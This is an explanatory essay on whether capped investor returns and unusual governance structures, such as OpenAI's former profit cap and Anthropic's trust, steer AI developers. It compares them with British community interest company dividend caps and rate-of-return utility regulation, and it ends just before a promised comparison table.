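# Capped returns and governance experiments: can they steer AI developers?

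## Why a technology developer would limit its own profit or control

Company law normally gives control of a business to the people who stand to profit from it. A few technology developers have loosened this link to try to keep a public purpose ahead of profit when the two conflict. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, capped what its investors could earn, and a nonprofit foundation still controls it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board and have no financial stake in the company. Outside AI, charitable foundations control a Danish brewer and a Swedish furniture chain, some companies have handed certain decisions to outside boards or to votes of their users, and some online organisations let holders of digital tokens vote on shared funds and software rules.

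### Who steers an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board in charge of a corporation's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware courts describe directors as the "duly elected and authorized representatives of the stockholders". Shareholders rarely make decisions about products or research themselves, but they have power over the people who do. Anthropic pointed out in a 2023 post about its governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock.

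The usual justification is that managers handle other people's money. Managers who do not own a business may overpay themselves or run it badly, and economists call the resulting losses agency costs. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) explains that shareholders have a reason to step in because overpaying an executive leaves less money for dividends.

The same mechanism can weaken a company's social commitments even when its shareholders share them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how it works. A bidder might offer to buy a company at a premium, which it can afford because it plans to drop costly pollution controls. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but their few shares will almost never decide the outcome, so they feel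 little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep their positions expect this and drop the controls before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales were writing about companies with widely traded shares. AI developers raised their early money privately, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the pressure on them comes from employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in the company's future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, uses the broader term "patrons" for everyone who supplies a firm or buys from it, including lenders, workers and sellers of equipment. Patrons can influence a firm without having a vote. An investor can refuse to fund the next round, engineers can resign, and a cloud company can withhold computing power. Each threat is stronger when that patron is harder to replace. The chapter's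 main evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. That is a single episode, but the reasoning holds more generally, because a rule that weakens shareholders' votes does not stop a supplier from walking away.

### Control rights and economic rights

Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both control rights and economic rights. Control rights are powers to elect directors, vote on company matters or block decisions. Economic rights cover dividends and a share of the company's value, including the residual claim, which is the right to whatever money remains after the firm has paid everyone else. Most firms give both to the same people, because those who control a firm but cannot take its earnings have little incentive to increase them.

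A company's charter can separate the right to profits from control of the board. Lantern, a hypothetical software company, has five directors. An investor holds 80% of its ordinary shares and the staff hold 20%. These shares carry all the dividends but elect only two directors. A trust holds one special share, which pays no dividends and elects the other three. If Lantern distributes a profit of $10 million, the investor receives $8 million, the staff $2 million and the trust nothing.

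Now the board has to decide whether to hold back a product for a year of safety testing. The delay would cost the investor $4 million in profit and the staff $1 million. In an ordinary company, an investor with 80% of the votes could replace any director who favoured the delay. At Lantern, the trust's three directors can order it over the investor's objection. They could also waste the same $5 million, and the trust would lose nothing in either case. If Lantern needs $100 million next year, the investor can decline to provide it, whatever the special share allows.

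Real companies have long used such arrangements. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a company in which two classes of stock elected two directors each and a third class elected the fifth. The company's lawyer held the third class of stock and used it to elect himself from 1950 until the dispute reached court in 1964. OpenAI has separated the two rights on a far larger scale. Its October 2025 recapitalization replaced capped profit interests with ordinary shares, leaving the OpenAI Foundation with 26% of the equity and Microsoft with roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

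Legal scholars disagree about how unusual this is. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict, because each raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. The only precedent they find for guardians who can override investors in this way is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker and former Unilever subsidiary. Hwang and Lund instead group the two AI developers with a broad family of nonprofit-controlled businesses that includes the brewer Carlsberg. Part of the difference may lie in who receives the money. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends from the brewer on research, so it has a direct interest in the brewer's profits. Anthropic's trustees have no such interest, which makes them more independent of investors but also gives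 them less reason to care whether the business does well.

### The ban on distributing profit

Nonprofits may earn a profit, and many do, but they may not pay it out to the people who control them, beyond salaries and limited performance pay. Lawyers call this ban the nondistribution constraint. Because of it, a nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody with money at stake can vote out bad managers.

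Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, gave the leading explanation of why anyone would choose such a restrictive form. His 1980 theory, known as contract failure, starts with buyers who cannot judge what they are paying for. A donor who pays Oxfam to feed famine victims in a distant country cannot see what the money bought. A firm with owners would have an incentive to deliver little or nothing, and donors who expected this would keep their money. If nobody in charge can pocket the surplus, the incentive to cheat shrinks. Hansmann applies the same reasoning to nursing homes, where sedating residents is a tempting way to save on care.

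Buyers in this position could also own the firm themselves. In the early twentieth century, American farmers who could not assess the content of commercial fertiliser set up cooperatives to make it. Investor-owned producers regained the market only once farmers could judge quality, which federal disclosure rules helped make possible. Donors to a famine charity are too scattered and change too often to organise like the farmers, so the workable answer is a firm with no owners.

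The theory has had critics from early on. Ira Mark Ellman, in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued in 1982 that the theory suits organisations that live on donations but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. Hwang and Lund observe that nonprofits control breweries and furniture makers, whose products anyone can judge. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms. These objections leave the ban with a modest role. It removes one motive for cheating, but managers can still pursue high pay, status or growth for its own sake.

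AI fits the theory awkwardly in any case, because customers can often tell whether a model's answers are useful to them, and the larger worry is about people who never bought anything. Anthropic bases its case for unusual governance on externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on third parties who did not agree to it. It lists national security risks and economic disruption among those that AI may create. Hansmann's donors give money to organisations they trust, and that money helps to fund restraint. But members of the public who bear a risk pay nothing to the developer that protects them from it, so a developer that holds back for their sake must find the money elsewhere.

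### Why developers with public missions took investors' money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that lived on donations. OpenAI (2024) put these at $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. By 2019 the lab estimated it would have to raise about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash it had received. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that the lab would need to spend billions on computing and staff. At a conference that October, Altman said OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019). For comparison, the charity United Way reported raising $4.6 billion a year.

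A nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that limited investors' returns. OpenAI's 2024 account of its need for money comes from a post arguing for a more conventional structure, so the company had a reason to stress that need. But the need was real, and Microsoft alone later invested about $13 billion.

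Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took investors' money for a similar reason. It holds that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and that commercial success helps pay for them. This argument is weaker if outsiders could do the same research on other companies' models. But a developer that accepts the argument needs investors and must decide how much power to give them.

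Limits on profit can also be good for business. Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can guide managers and motivate staff, partly filling the role that shareholders play in other organisations. They also argue that people believe in a purpose only when the organisation visibly gives up profit for it. If they are right, a developer might limit its profit partly to recruit scarce researchers.

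### Three legal building blocks

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests.

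In a foundation-owned company, a nonprofit foundation that has no owners controls a business, which may also have other shareholders. The foundation's board typically chooses its own successors, so outside investors cannot vote it out.

Charitable trust law requires a charity to use its assets for their stated purpose. State attorneys general are the main enforcers of this law, but Hwang and Lund note that their offices generally lack the resources and incentives to watch charities closely. Delaware does not let donors sue in the attorney general's place.

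### Four questions for each case

Structures as different as a profit cap and a token vote become comparable when one puts the same questions to each:

- **What money or decision does it bind?** A cap on returns limits payouts and leaves product decisions alone. A right to elect directors reaches those decisions but may leave investors' profits untouched.
- **Who can undo it?** If the managers whom a rule restrains can repeal it, the rule is little more than a statement of intent.
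- **Who can enforce it?** An enforcer needs legal standing, enough information to notice a breach, and a reason to act.
- **Did it ever cause a costly choice that profit alone would not explain?** The cost might be a delayed product, a lost investor or money paid to someone else.

Charters and statutes answer much of the first three questions. It is far harder to establish whether a structure caused a developer to make a costly choice, because nobody assigns these structures at random. The economist Harold Demsetz, in *The Structure of Ownership*, described a firm's ownership as "an endogenous outcome of a maximizing process", meaning that the same aims and circumstances shape both the firm's ownership and its conduct. Founders who worry about AI risk are more likely to set up a trust, and also more likely to delay a risky product whether or not a trust exists. Because of this selection problem,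 an observer who sees both the trust and the delay cannot tell whether one caused the other.

Hospitals show how easily survival rates can mislead. Hwang and Lund cite research in which about 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals closed each year, against roughly 0.2% of nonprofit ones. The nonprofit form may make hospitals more durable, but it may also attract founders who would keep a struggling hospital open under any form. Hwang and Lund think purpose influences both the choice of form and later success. Hansmann gives another reason to distrust survival as a measure of merit. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep the proceeds of a sale and may lose their jobs if they sell, so an inefficient nonprofit can persist long after an owner would have sold it.

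It is also hard to tell whether a company is sacrificing profit, because one that delays a product may be protecting its reputation and future sales. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success usually align in its day-to-day decisions. The informative cases are those where the two conflict and the people in charge disagree. If Lantern's two investor-elected directors vote to release the product and the trust's three directors stop them, the special share has plainly changed the result. A unanimous vote for delay would be much weaker evidence, because the investor's directors might have wanted the delay anyway or given way because they expected to lose.

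## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, around 100 people, into OpenAI LP, a new for-profit subsidiary set up as a limited partnership. The OpenAI nonprofit ran the business as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who held a financial stake but did not run it. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much each limited partner could ever receive. Any returns above those limits belonged to the nonprofit.

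OpenAI capped investor returns because it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff if it succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work. With ordinary shares, much of that value would have gone to early investors. The cap let OpenAI offer investors a return that justified the risk and keep the rest for the public.

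### The 2019 terms

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each limited partner. First-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk.

A hundredfold limit is very high. When OpenAI announced the structure, TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. The first round raised a little over $100 million, according to OpenAI figures repeated by ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, so its investors could together receive roughly $10 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 under a separate cap, which OpenAI declined to disclose to Fortune (2019).

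Later multiples were lower. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. No single cap ever applied to all investors, so the post suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with its investors.

The contracts also weakened investors' claim to returns below the cap. Investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only directors who held no stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained in November 2023. So investors with a hundredfold cap were not promised a hundredfold return, or any return by a particular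 date.

### Who would be paid first

The fullest account of the order of payment dates from January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the terms from documents that Fortune had seen:

1. OpenAI's first investors recover their original capital.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered the $13 billion it has invested in total.
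3. Microsoft's share drops to 49% until it has earned a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees share another 49% until they have earned about $150 billion.
4. The shares of Microsoft and the other holders pass to the nonprofit once they hit their caps.

Fortune's *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (2023) also gives these figures for Microsoft. Both articles rely on documents seen by the same magazine, so they count as one piece of evidence. The figures do fit Altman's remark, since $92 billion is about seven times $13 billion.

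After Microsoft recovered its $13 billion, OpenAI might have had to distribute about another $306 billion in profit before the nonprofit owned all further profit. Microsoft would take $92 billion of the first $188 billion, and the other holders would take the same. The remaining 2%, just under $4 billion, presumably belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft's 49% share would then pass to the nonprofit, which would collect about $60 billion of the next $118 billion while the other holders received their last $58 billion. OpenAI was far from earning this much, projecting revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022.

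Kahn wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft". The financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the loan ending with the nonprofit's board writing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running OpenAI for humanity (quoted in Willison, 2023). Ordinary shareholders cannot be paid off this way, because their claim on profits has no upper limit.

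The cap may not have been fixed even for existing investors. The Economist reported that a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. The forum post on the cap attributes the same claim to The Information, a technology news site, and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten increases.

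### What the nonprofit exchanged

The nonprofit gave up its residual claim in the October 2025 recapitalization and took 26% of the ordinary shares. In a simple model, let V be the total value that OpenAI ever distributes to everyone with a financial claim on it, and C the sum of all the capped claims. The nonprofit received max(V − C, 0) under the old structure, meaning whatever was left after the capped claims, or nothing if they used up everything. It receives 0.26V under the new one. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. The new shares are worth more to the nonprofit if V is below that level, and the old claim is worth more if V is above it.

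OpenAI never published C. The table uses an invented figure of $300 billion.

| Total distributed (V) | Old residual claim | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The invented figure is close to Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion, which Zvi Mowshowitz cites in a blog post on the recapitalization, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Using Levine's estimate, the two claims are equal at a total value of about $368 billion.

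The model ignores timing, although the nonprofit would have waited longest for its money under the old structure. It also assumes that OpenAI distributes the same total either way, although the main argument for removing the cap was that doing so would bring in more capital and make the company larger. New investors would have added to C under the old structure, and they dilute the 26% under the new one. The model omits the nonprofit's control rights and a warrant it received alongside its shares. Finally, it assumes that capped claims are paid in full before the nonprofit receives anything, whereas the reported terms gave the nonprofit a growing share before the last cap was reached. This affects only the middle of the range, because once every cap has been reached, the nonprofit's total is V − C regardless of the order of payment.

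Nobody knew V in 2025, so the value of the old claim depended on the odds of a very large outcome. If C is still $300 billion, and OpenAI has a 10% chance of distributing $1 trillion and a 90% chance of distributing $200 billion, the old claim is worth $70 billion on average and the new shares about $73 billion. If the chance of the larger outcome rises to 30%, the averages become $210 billion for the old claim and about $114 billion for the new shares. People who agree on the contract's terms can therefore disagree about whether the trade was fair.

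The reported 20% increases matter at least as much. If they compounded and applied to every capped claim, $300 billion would grow to about $1.86 trillion after ten increases. The nonprofit would then get nothing under the old rules from a total distribution of $1 trillion, and its old and new claims would be equal only at about $2.5 trillion. The nonprofit gave up a fortune only if the increases were never adopted, if they applied to only some capped claims, or if OpenAI would earn its money quickly or on an enormous scale.

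### Why the cap did little to guide decisions

A cap does not change what an investor gains from an extra dollar of profit until the investor reaches it. An investor with 49% of profits up to $92 billion gets 49 cents of each additional dollar, just as an uncapped investor with the same share would. Once the cap is reached, the investor gets nothing from further profits. In 2022, OpenAI's investors were far below the cap, so it gave them no new reason to prefer another six months of testing to an early product launch.

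In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court exhibits, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was therefore neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly through Azure, the cloud business that sold OpenAI its computing power. The cap applied only to investors' profits, so it did not limit what Microsoft earned from those sales or from its separate right to a share of OpenAI's revenue. The two companies limited that revenue share to a total of $38 billion only in 2026, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

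Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued both companies, took much the same view of high caps. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that when Musk was asked in court whether a capped OpenAI could still count as a nonprofit, he answered that "it depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit".

The exhibits also show ordinary commercial pressure while the cap was in force. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had called a $100 million revenue target important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. Musk's side chose these documents to support its lawsuit, so they are a partial record. But one would expect such pressure at a company whose investors were still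 far below the cap on their returns.

A better argument for the cap is that it discourages investors from gambling on enormous prizes. If the first company to build AGI might earn trillions, its investors have a reason to accept great risks to be first, and a cap removes most of that reward. Suppose OpenAI can follow a careful plan that is certain to distribute $200 billion, or a fast plan with a 10% chance of distributing $5 trillion and a 90% chance of distributing nothing. Without a cap, investors who own the whole company would get $500 billion on average from the fast plan, so they would choose it. If a cap limits their total returns to $300 billion, they would get only $30 billion on average from the fast plan, so they would prefer the careful one.

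The logic is sound, but it applies to people with capped claims, and at OpenAI the nonprofit's board had the final say. The nonprofit had the opposite financial interest. In the same example, it would get nothing from the careful plan and an average of $470 billion from the fast one, because it would be paid only after the capped claims had been paid in full. A board that wanted to maximise the charity's income would have chosen the fast plan despite its risk. The safeguard against this was the board's duty to put the mission first, which was part of OpenAI's control rules and would have applied with or without a cap.

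The cap probably reduced pressure on the board somewhat, because Microsoft and the staff had less to gain from a runaway success than they would have had with ordinary shares, and so less to lose if the board gave one up. This might have made it easier to honour an OpenAI pledge to merge with a like-minded rival if that would avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. But competitors' investors had no such limit, and money is only one reason to want to be first. It is hard to find an OpenAI decision before 2025 that the cap explains.

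The cap would mainly have affected who received the money if OpenAI became extremely successful. Altman once said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" that. The cap was a serious answer to that worry, but it did little to change how OpenAI behaved before reaching that point.

### Why OpenAI removed it

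OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to replace the structure. It had recently raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round in history, and wanted to raise more. Fortune (2024) wrote that the company's structure and the cap might have kept some potential investors away.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed to invest $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, according to ProMarket, citing the New York Times. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, an industry newsletter article, reports that the $20 billion at risk also depended on lifting the cap.

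Altman gave a broader reason in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He also estimated that serving everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

This reasoning is partly persuasive. If one company is likely to capture most of the value of AGI, it matters a great deal who gets its profits above a few hundred billion dollars. With many competitors, each is less likely to earn that much, and investors who dislike a cap can fund a rival without one. A lab that keeps its cap may therefore fall behind.

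But if competition makes profits above the cap unlikely, as the argument holds, the cap costs investors little and they should accept it without much persuasion. SoftBank's condition suggests that it saw a fair chance of the very large profits that the cap reserved for the public. Such profits may not have seemed remote by 2025. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would already have reached their hundredfold limit at the 2025 valuation of $300 billion.

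Fundraising also explains only part of OpenAI's decision to remove the cap. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old limits for investors who had agreed to them. He argues that past investors, especially Microsoft, received hundreds of billions of dollars in value "in exchange for nothing".

The most likely reason for including them is Microsoft's bargaining power. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire reports that this gave Microsoft an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, and a Microsoft executive testified that its approval rights covered the recapitalization. OpenAI therefore could not create uncapped shares for SoftBank without the consent of an investor that also wanted its own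 cap removed. Microsoft made concessions, including giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Fortune, 2025).

The nonprofit's board and the largest investor could together undo the cap, and the investor stood to profit from doing so. OpenAI said the residual claim was meant to benefit everyone, but the public had no vote. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene on the public's behalf, and they let the recapitalization go ahead after negotiating changes.

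### Whether the charity lost money

Mowshowitz puts the transfer from the nonprofit to private holders at more than $250 billion and says there is a plausible case for over $500 billion. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time, including the nonprofit's interest, and the nonprofit's new stake was worth $130 billion. A loss of $250 billion would mean the nonprofit's old claim had been worth $380 billion, leaving just $120 billion for Microsoft and everyone else.

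A loss of $250 billion is possible, but only if much of OpenAI's value lies in unlikely but gigantic successes, as Mowshowitz believes and as OpenAI believed when it designed the cap. If OpenAI were certain to distribute $500 billion and the caps added up to Levine's $272 billion, the old claim would have been worth $228 billion and the loss would be $98 billion. The market price doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI had already announced that it would drop the cap when that price was set, and buyers could take that into account.

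OpenAI has replied by emphasising when the money arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A 26% stake also has value if OpenAI does only moderately well, in which case the old claim would have paid little or nothing. The foundation can sell some of its shares or borrow against them, though a large sale could take time because the company is private. It would have struggled to find a buyer for the old claim, which covered only profits above an undisclosed threshold.

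The foundation's accounts partly support this reply. It began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held OpenAI equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Its grants that year came to about $41 million. They have since grown, and *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the most recent eight months of 2026, but most of the promised benefit still consists of shares.

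The stake's dollar value also owes more to OpenAI's rising valuation than to hard bargaining over the percentage. A year before the recapitalization, Mowshowitz's essay *The Mask Comes Off* discussed a reported proposal to give the nonprofit about a quarter of the company, a stake then worth around $37.5 billion. The final share was 26%. The main improvement over the earlier plan was that the nonprofit kept control.

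OpenAI presents the warrant as compensation for the extreme upside the foundation gave up. It describes the warrant as a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price exceeds that level. Leaving aside new share issues, tenfold growth from $500 billion means a company worth $5 trillion in 2040. The warrant therefore pays nothing across a wide range of outcomes in which the old claim would have been worth far more than 26%. Above that range it could narrow the gap, but OpenAI's public description does not say how many shares the foundation would get. On the invented figures above, the nonprofit would have received $9.7 trillion of a $10 trillion total distribution under the old structure. Its 26% would bring in $2.6 trillion, so the warrant would have to supply another $7.1 trillion to match that.

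Altman's letter said the change was "not a sale". In economic terms it was an exchange of one claim for another, and OpenAI has not released the numbers needed to tell whether the two were equal in value. OpenAI says independent financial advisers counselled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Musk's lawsuit did not establish whether the exchange was equal either. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

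## Other limits on returns: social enterprises, utilities and the windfall clause

OpenAI dropped its cap before it had profits to distribute, so the cap provides no evidence of how investors and managers behave once a limit binds. Other limits have a longer record. Britain has capped the dividends of one type of company since 2005, and American states have limited what electricity and telephone companies may earn for about a century. Some limits are a percentage of the year's profit and others a percentage of the capital invested, while OpenAI's was a multiple of the original investment. The choice of measure affects how a company behaves as well as how much its investors receive.

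### British community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that trades for the benefit of a community, for example by running a village shop or a nursing service. Parliament created the form in 2004, and a public official, the CIC Regulator, decides which applicants qualify. Every CIC has an asset lock, which means that it may not transfer assets for less than market value and that any assets left when it closes go to a charity or another body with a similar lock.

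The lock would achieve little if shareholders could take out all the profits as dividends. The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) describes the two limits that the original rules placed on companies with private shareholders:

- Total dividends could not exceed 35% of distributable profits, the profits that a company may legally pay out.
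- The yearly dividend on each share could not exceed a percentage of its paid-up value, the amount the company had originally received for it. This percentage was the Bank of England's base rate plus five points.

A separate cap covered loans whose interest depended on the company's performance, because investors could otherwise have avoided the dividend limits by lending instead of buying shares. CICs could still pay commercial rates on ordinary loans.

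Sara Burgess, the regulator from 2007 to 2015, raised the per-share limit to 20% in 2010, but companies did not adopt the share model more often. Of the 8,666 CICs on the register in November 2013, 78% had no shares. Only 1,107, about one in eight, could pay dividends to private investors.

Burgess consulted again in 2013. Of the 38 respondents who answered the questions on the caps, 22 found the double cap too cumbersome and 9 did not. One fund manager wrote that its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to do so under the existing restrictions. Opponents of change, many of them from the cooperative movement, feared that profit-seeking investors would gradually take over CICs and look for other ways around the asset lock. The sample was small and included only six CICs, and the funders who asked for looser limits stood to gain from them. Burgess also had the results of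 a 2012 survey sent to 7,085 CICs, which included a recommendation to cut the link to paid-up value.

An example that Burgess used is a stronger argument against the per-share dividend limit than the consultation. Four founders each hold a single £1 share in a CIC with distributable profits of £2,858. The 35% cap leaves £1,000 for dividends, but the 20% per-share limit allows each founder only 20p. Founders who contribute years of work and very little money gain almost nothing under this rule. The rule also made shares hard to sell, since a buyer who paid £4 for a £1 share would still get at most 20p a year, a return of 5%. Burgess reported that very few CICs had ever declared a dividend, and that almost all of those had calculated it wrongly.

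Burgess kept the 35% cap and recommended abolishing the per-share cap. The regulator could change the level of a cap with a minister's approval, but removing one required legislation. According to the CIC Regulator's *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place*, the per-share cap ended on 1 October 2014 and the limit on performance-related interest rose from 10% to 20%. Each founder in the example could now receive £250.

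### What changed after 2014

The headline of Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies* (2013) reflects the high expectations for the reform. But the CIC Regulator's *Operational Report First Quarter 2015-2016* (2015) shows that 2,500 of 11,196 CICs (22%) had shares in June 2015, the same proportion as before the reform. Approvals of new CICs of all kinds grew by 21% in the financial year before the reform, 3% in the year of the reform and 6% in the year after.

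Nine months is a short time to judge a reform, and the 22% includes companies that may pay dividends only to charities and similar bodies. There is little later evidence. *The Community Interest Company*, a 2020 article in the journal *Social Business*, still found a preference for the form without shares, and found that only 2% of CICs had become large companies. It also found little published information about CICs' financial success, so it is hard to tell whether those with shares raised more money after 2014.

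The register has grown greatly since then, reaching 37,081 companies in March 2025, according to the CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). Removing a rule that applied to one CIC in eight can explain little of this growth. Pioneers Post's *Record number of community interest companies amid rise of grant funds* (2021) reports that the regulator's office attributed much of the 2020–21 surge to the pandemic. The per-share cap was badly designed, but it was probably not the main deterrent to investors. One respondent in 2013 had blamed the lack of a tax incentive instead, and investors may also have expected small community businesses to earn little profit under any rules.

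Enforcement has been light. The regulator's office received 36 complaints in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigation. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, argues that few people complain because few know the office exists. Britain's Fundraising Regulator received 73 complaints about CICs in a similar period. Preston also notes that the office had an income of £474,000, around 1% of the Charity Commission's government budget, and that ministers want to merge it into the national company registry. Preston's claim that the office never investigates is slightly overstated, because the CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2019) mentions a "first major investigation" nearing completion, fourteen years after the office was set up.

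The regulator's staff do screen applicants. In 2015 solar energy companies rushed to register as CICs before a subsidy deadline, and Burgess worried that the form might become a way to enrich ordinary energy firms. The office asked the applicants extra questions and approved 85 companies. The concern was reasonable because a dividend cap does not limit what a company pays its suppliers. An energy firm could profit by selling equipment or services to a CIC, much as Microsoft profited from selling computing power to OpenAI.

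The British cap is much harder to remove than OpenAI's was, because a CIC's directors and investors cannot lift it by agreeing among themselves. They have to persuade the government. Critics of the per-share limit did so, but when the government dropped that limit, it kept the 35% cap.

### Utilities with a set return on capital

An electricity network usually has no competitors, so a public regulator controls its prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, the traditional American method, the company may charge enough to cover its operating costs and earn a set percentage on the capital it has invested. The abolished CIC limit was similarly based on invested capital. Under the 20% rule, a founder would have needed 1,250 £1 shares to receive the full £250, so founders had to put in more capital to raise the permitted dividend.

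Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, economists at the RAND Corporation, worked out what this does to a company in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). Suppose a firm uses capital K and labour L to earn revenue R. Each dollar of capital costs r a year, each unit of labour costs w, and the regulator allows a return of s on capital, where s is greater than r. The firm maximises its profit, R − wL − rK, but what it keeps after paying for labour may not exceed the allowed return:

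R − wL ≤ sK

When this limit binds, the firm's best choice comes from maximising

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

The multiplier λ is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. It lies between 0 and 1. Write R_K and R_L for the extra revenue from one more unit of capital and of labour. Setting the derivatives to zero gives:

- **For labour:** (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w.
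- **For capital:** (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, so R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r).

Dividing the second result by the first gives the Averch–Johnson condition:

R_K / R_L = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)] · (s − r)/w

A firm that minimized the cost of its output would set this ratio equal to r/w. The regulated firm sets it lower, so it keeps adding capital even when another dollar of it adds less revenue than it costs. It does this because each dollar of capital costs r but raises the firm's permitted earnings by s.

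In a numerical example, capital costs 8% a year and the regulator allows a 10% return. Labour is measured in dollars of pay, so w = 1. Output is the square root of KL, and a 1% price cut raises sales by about 4%. The multiplier is then 0.5, and the condition gives 0.08 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.06, so the firm behaves as though capital cost 6%. The table compares this firm with an unregulated one and with the cheapest way of producing the same output.

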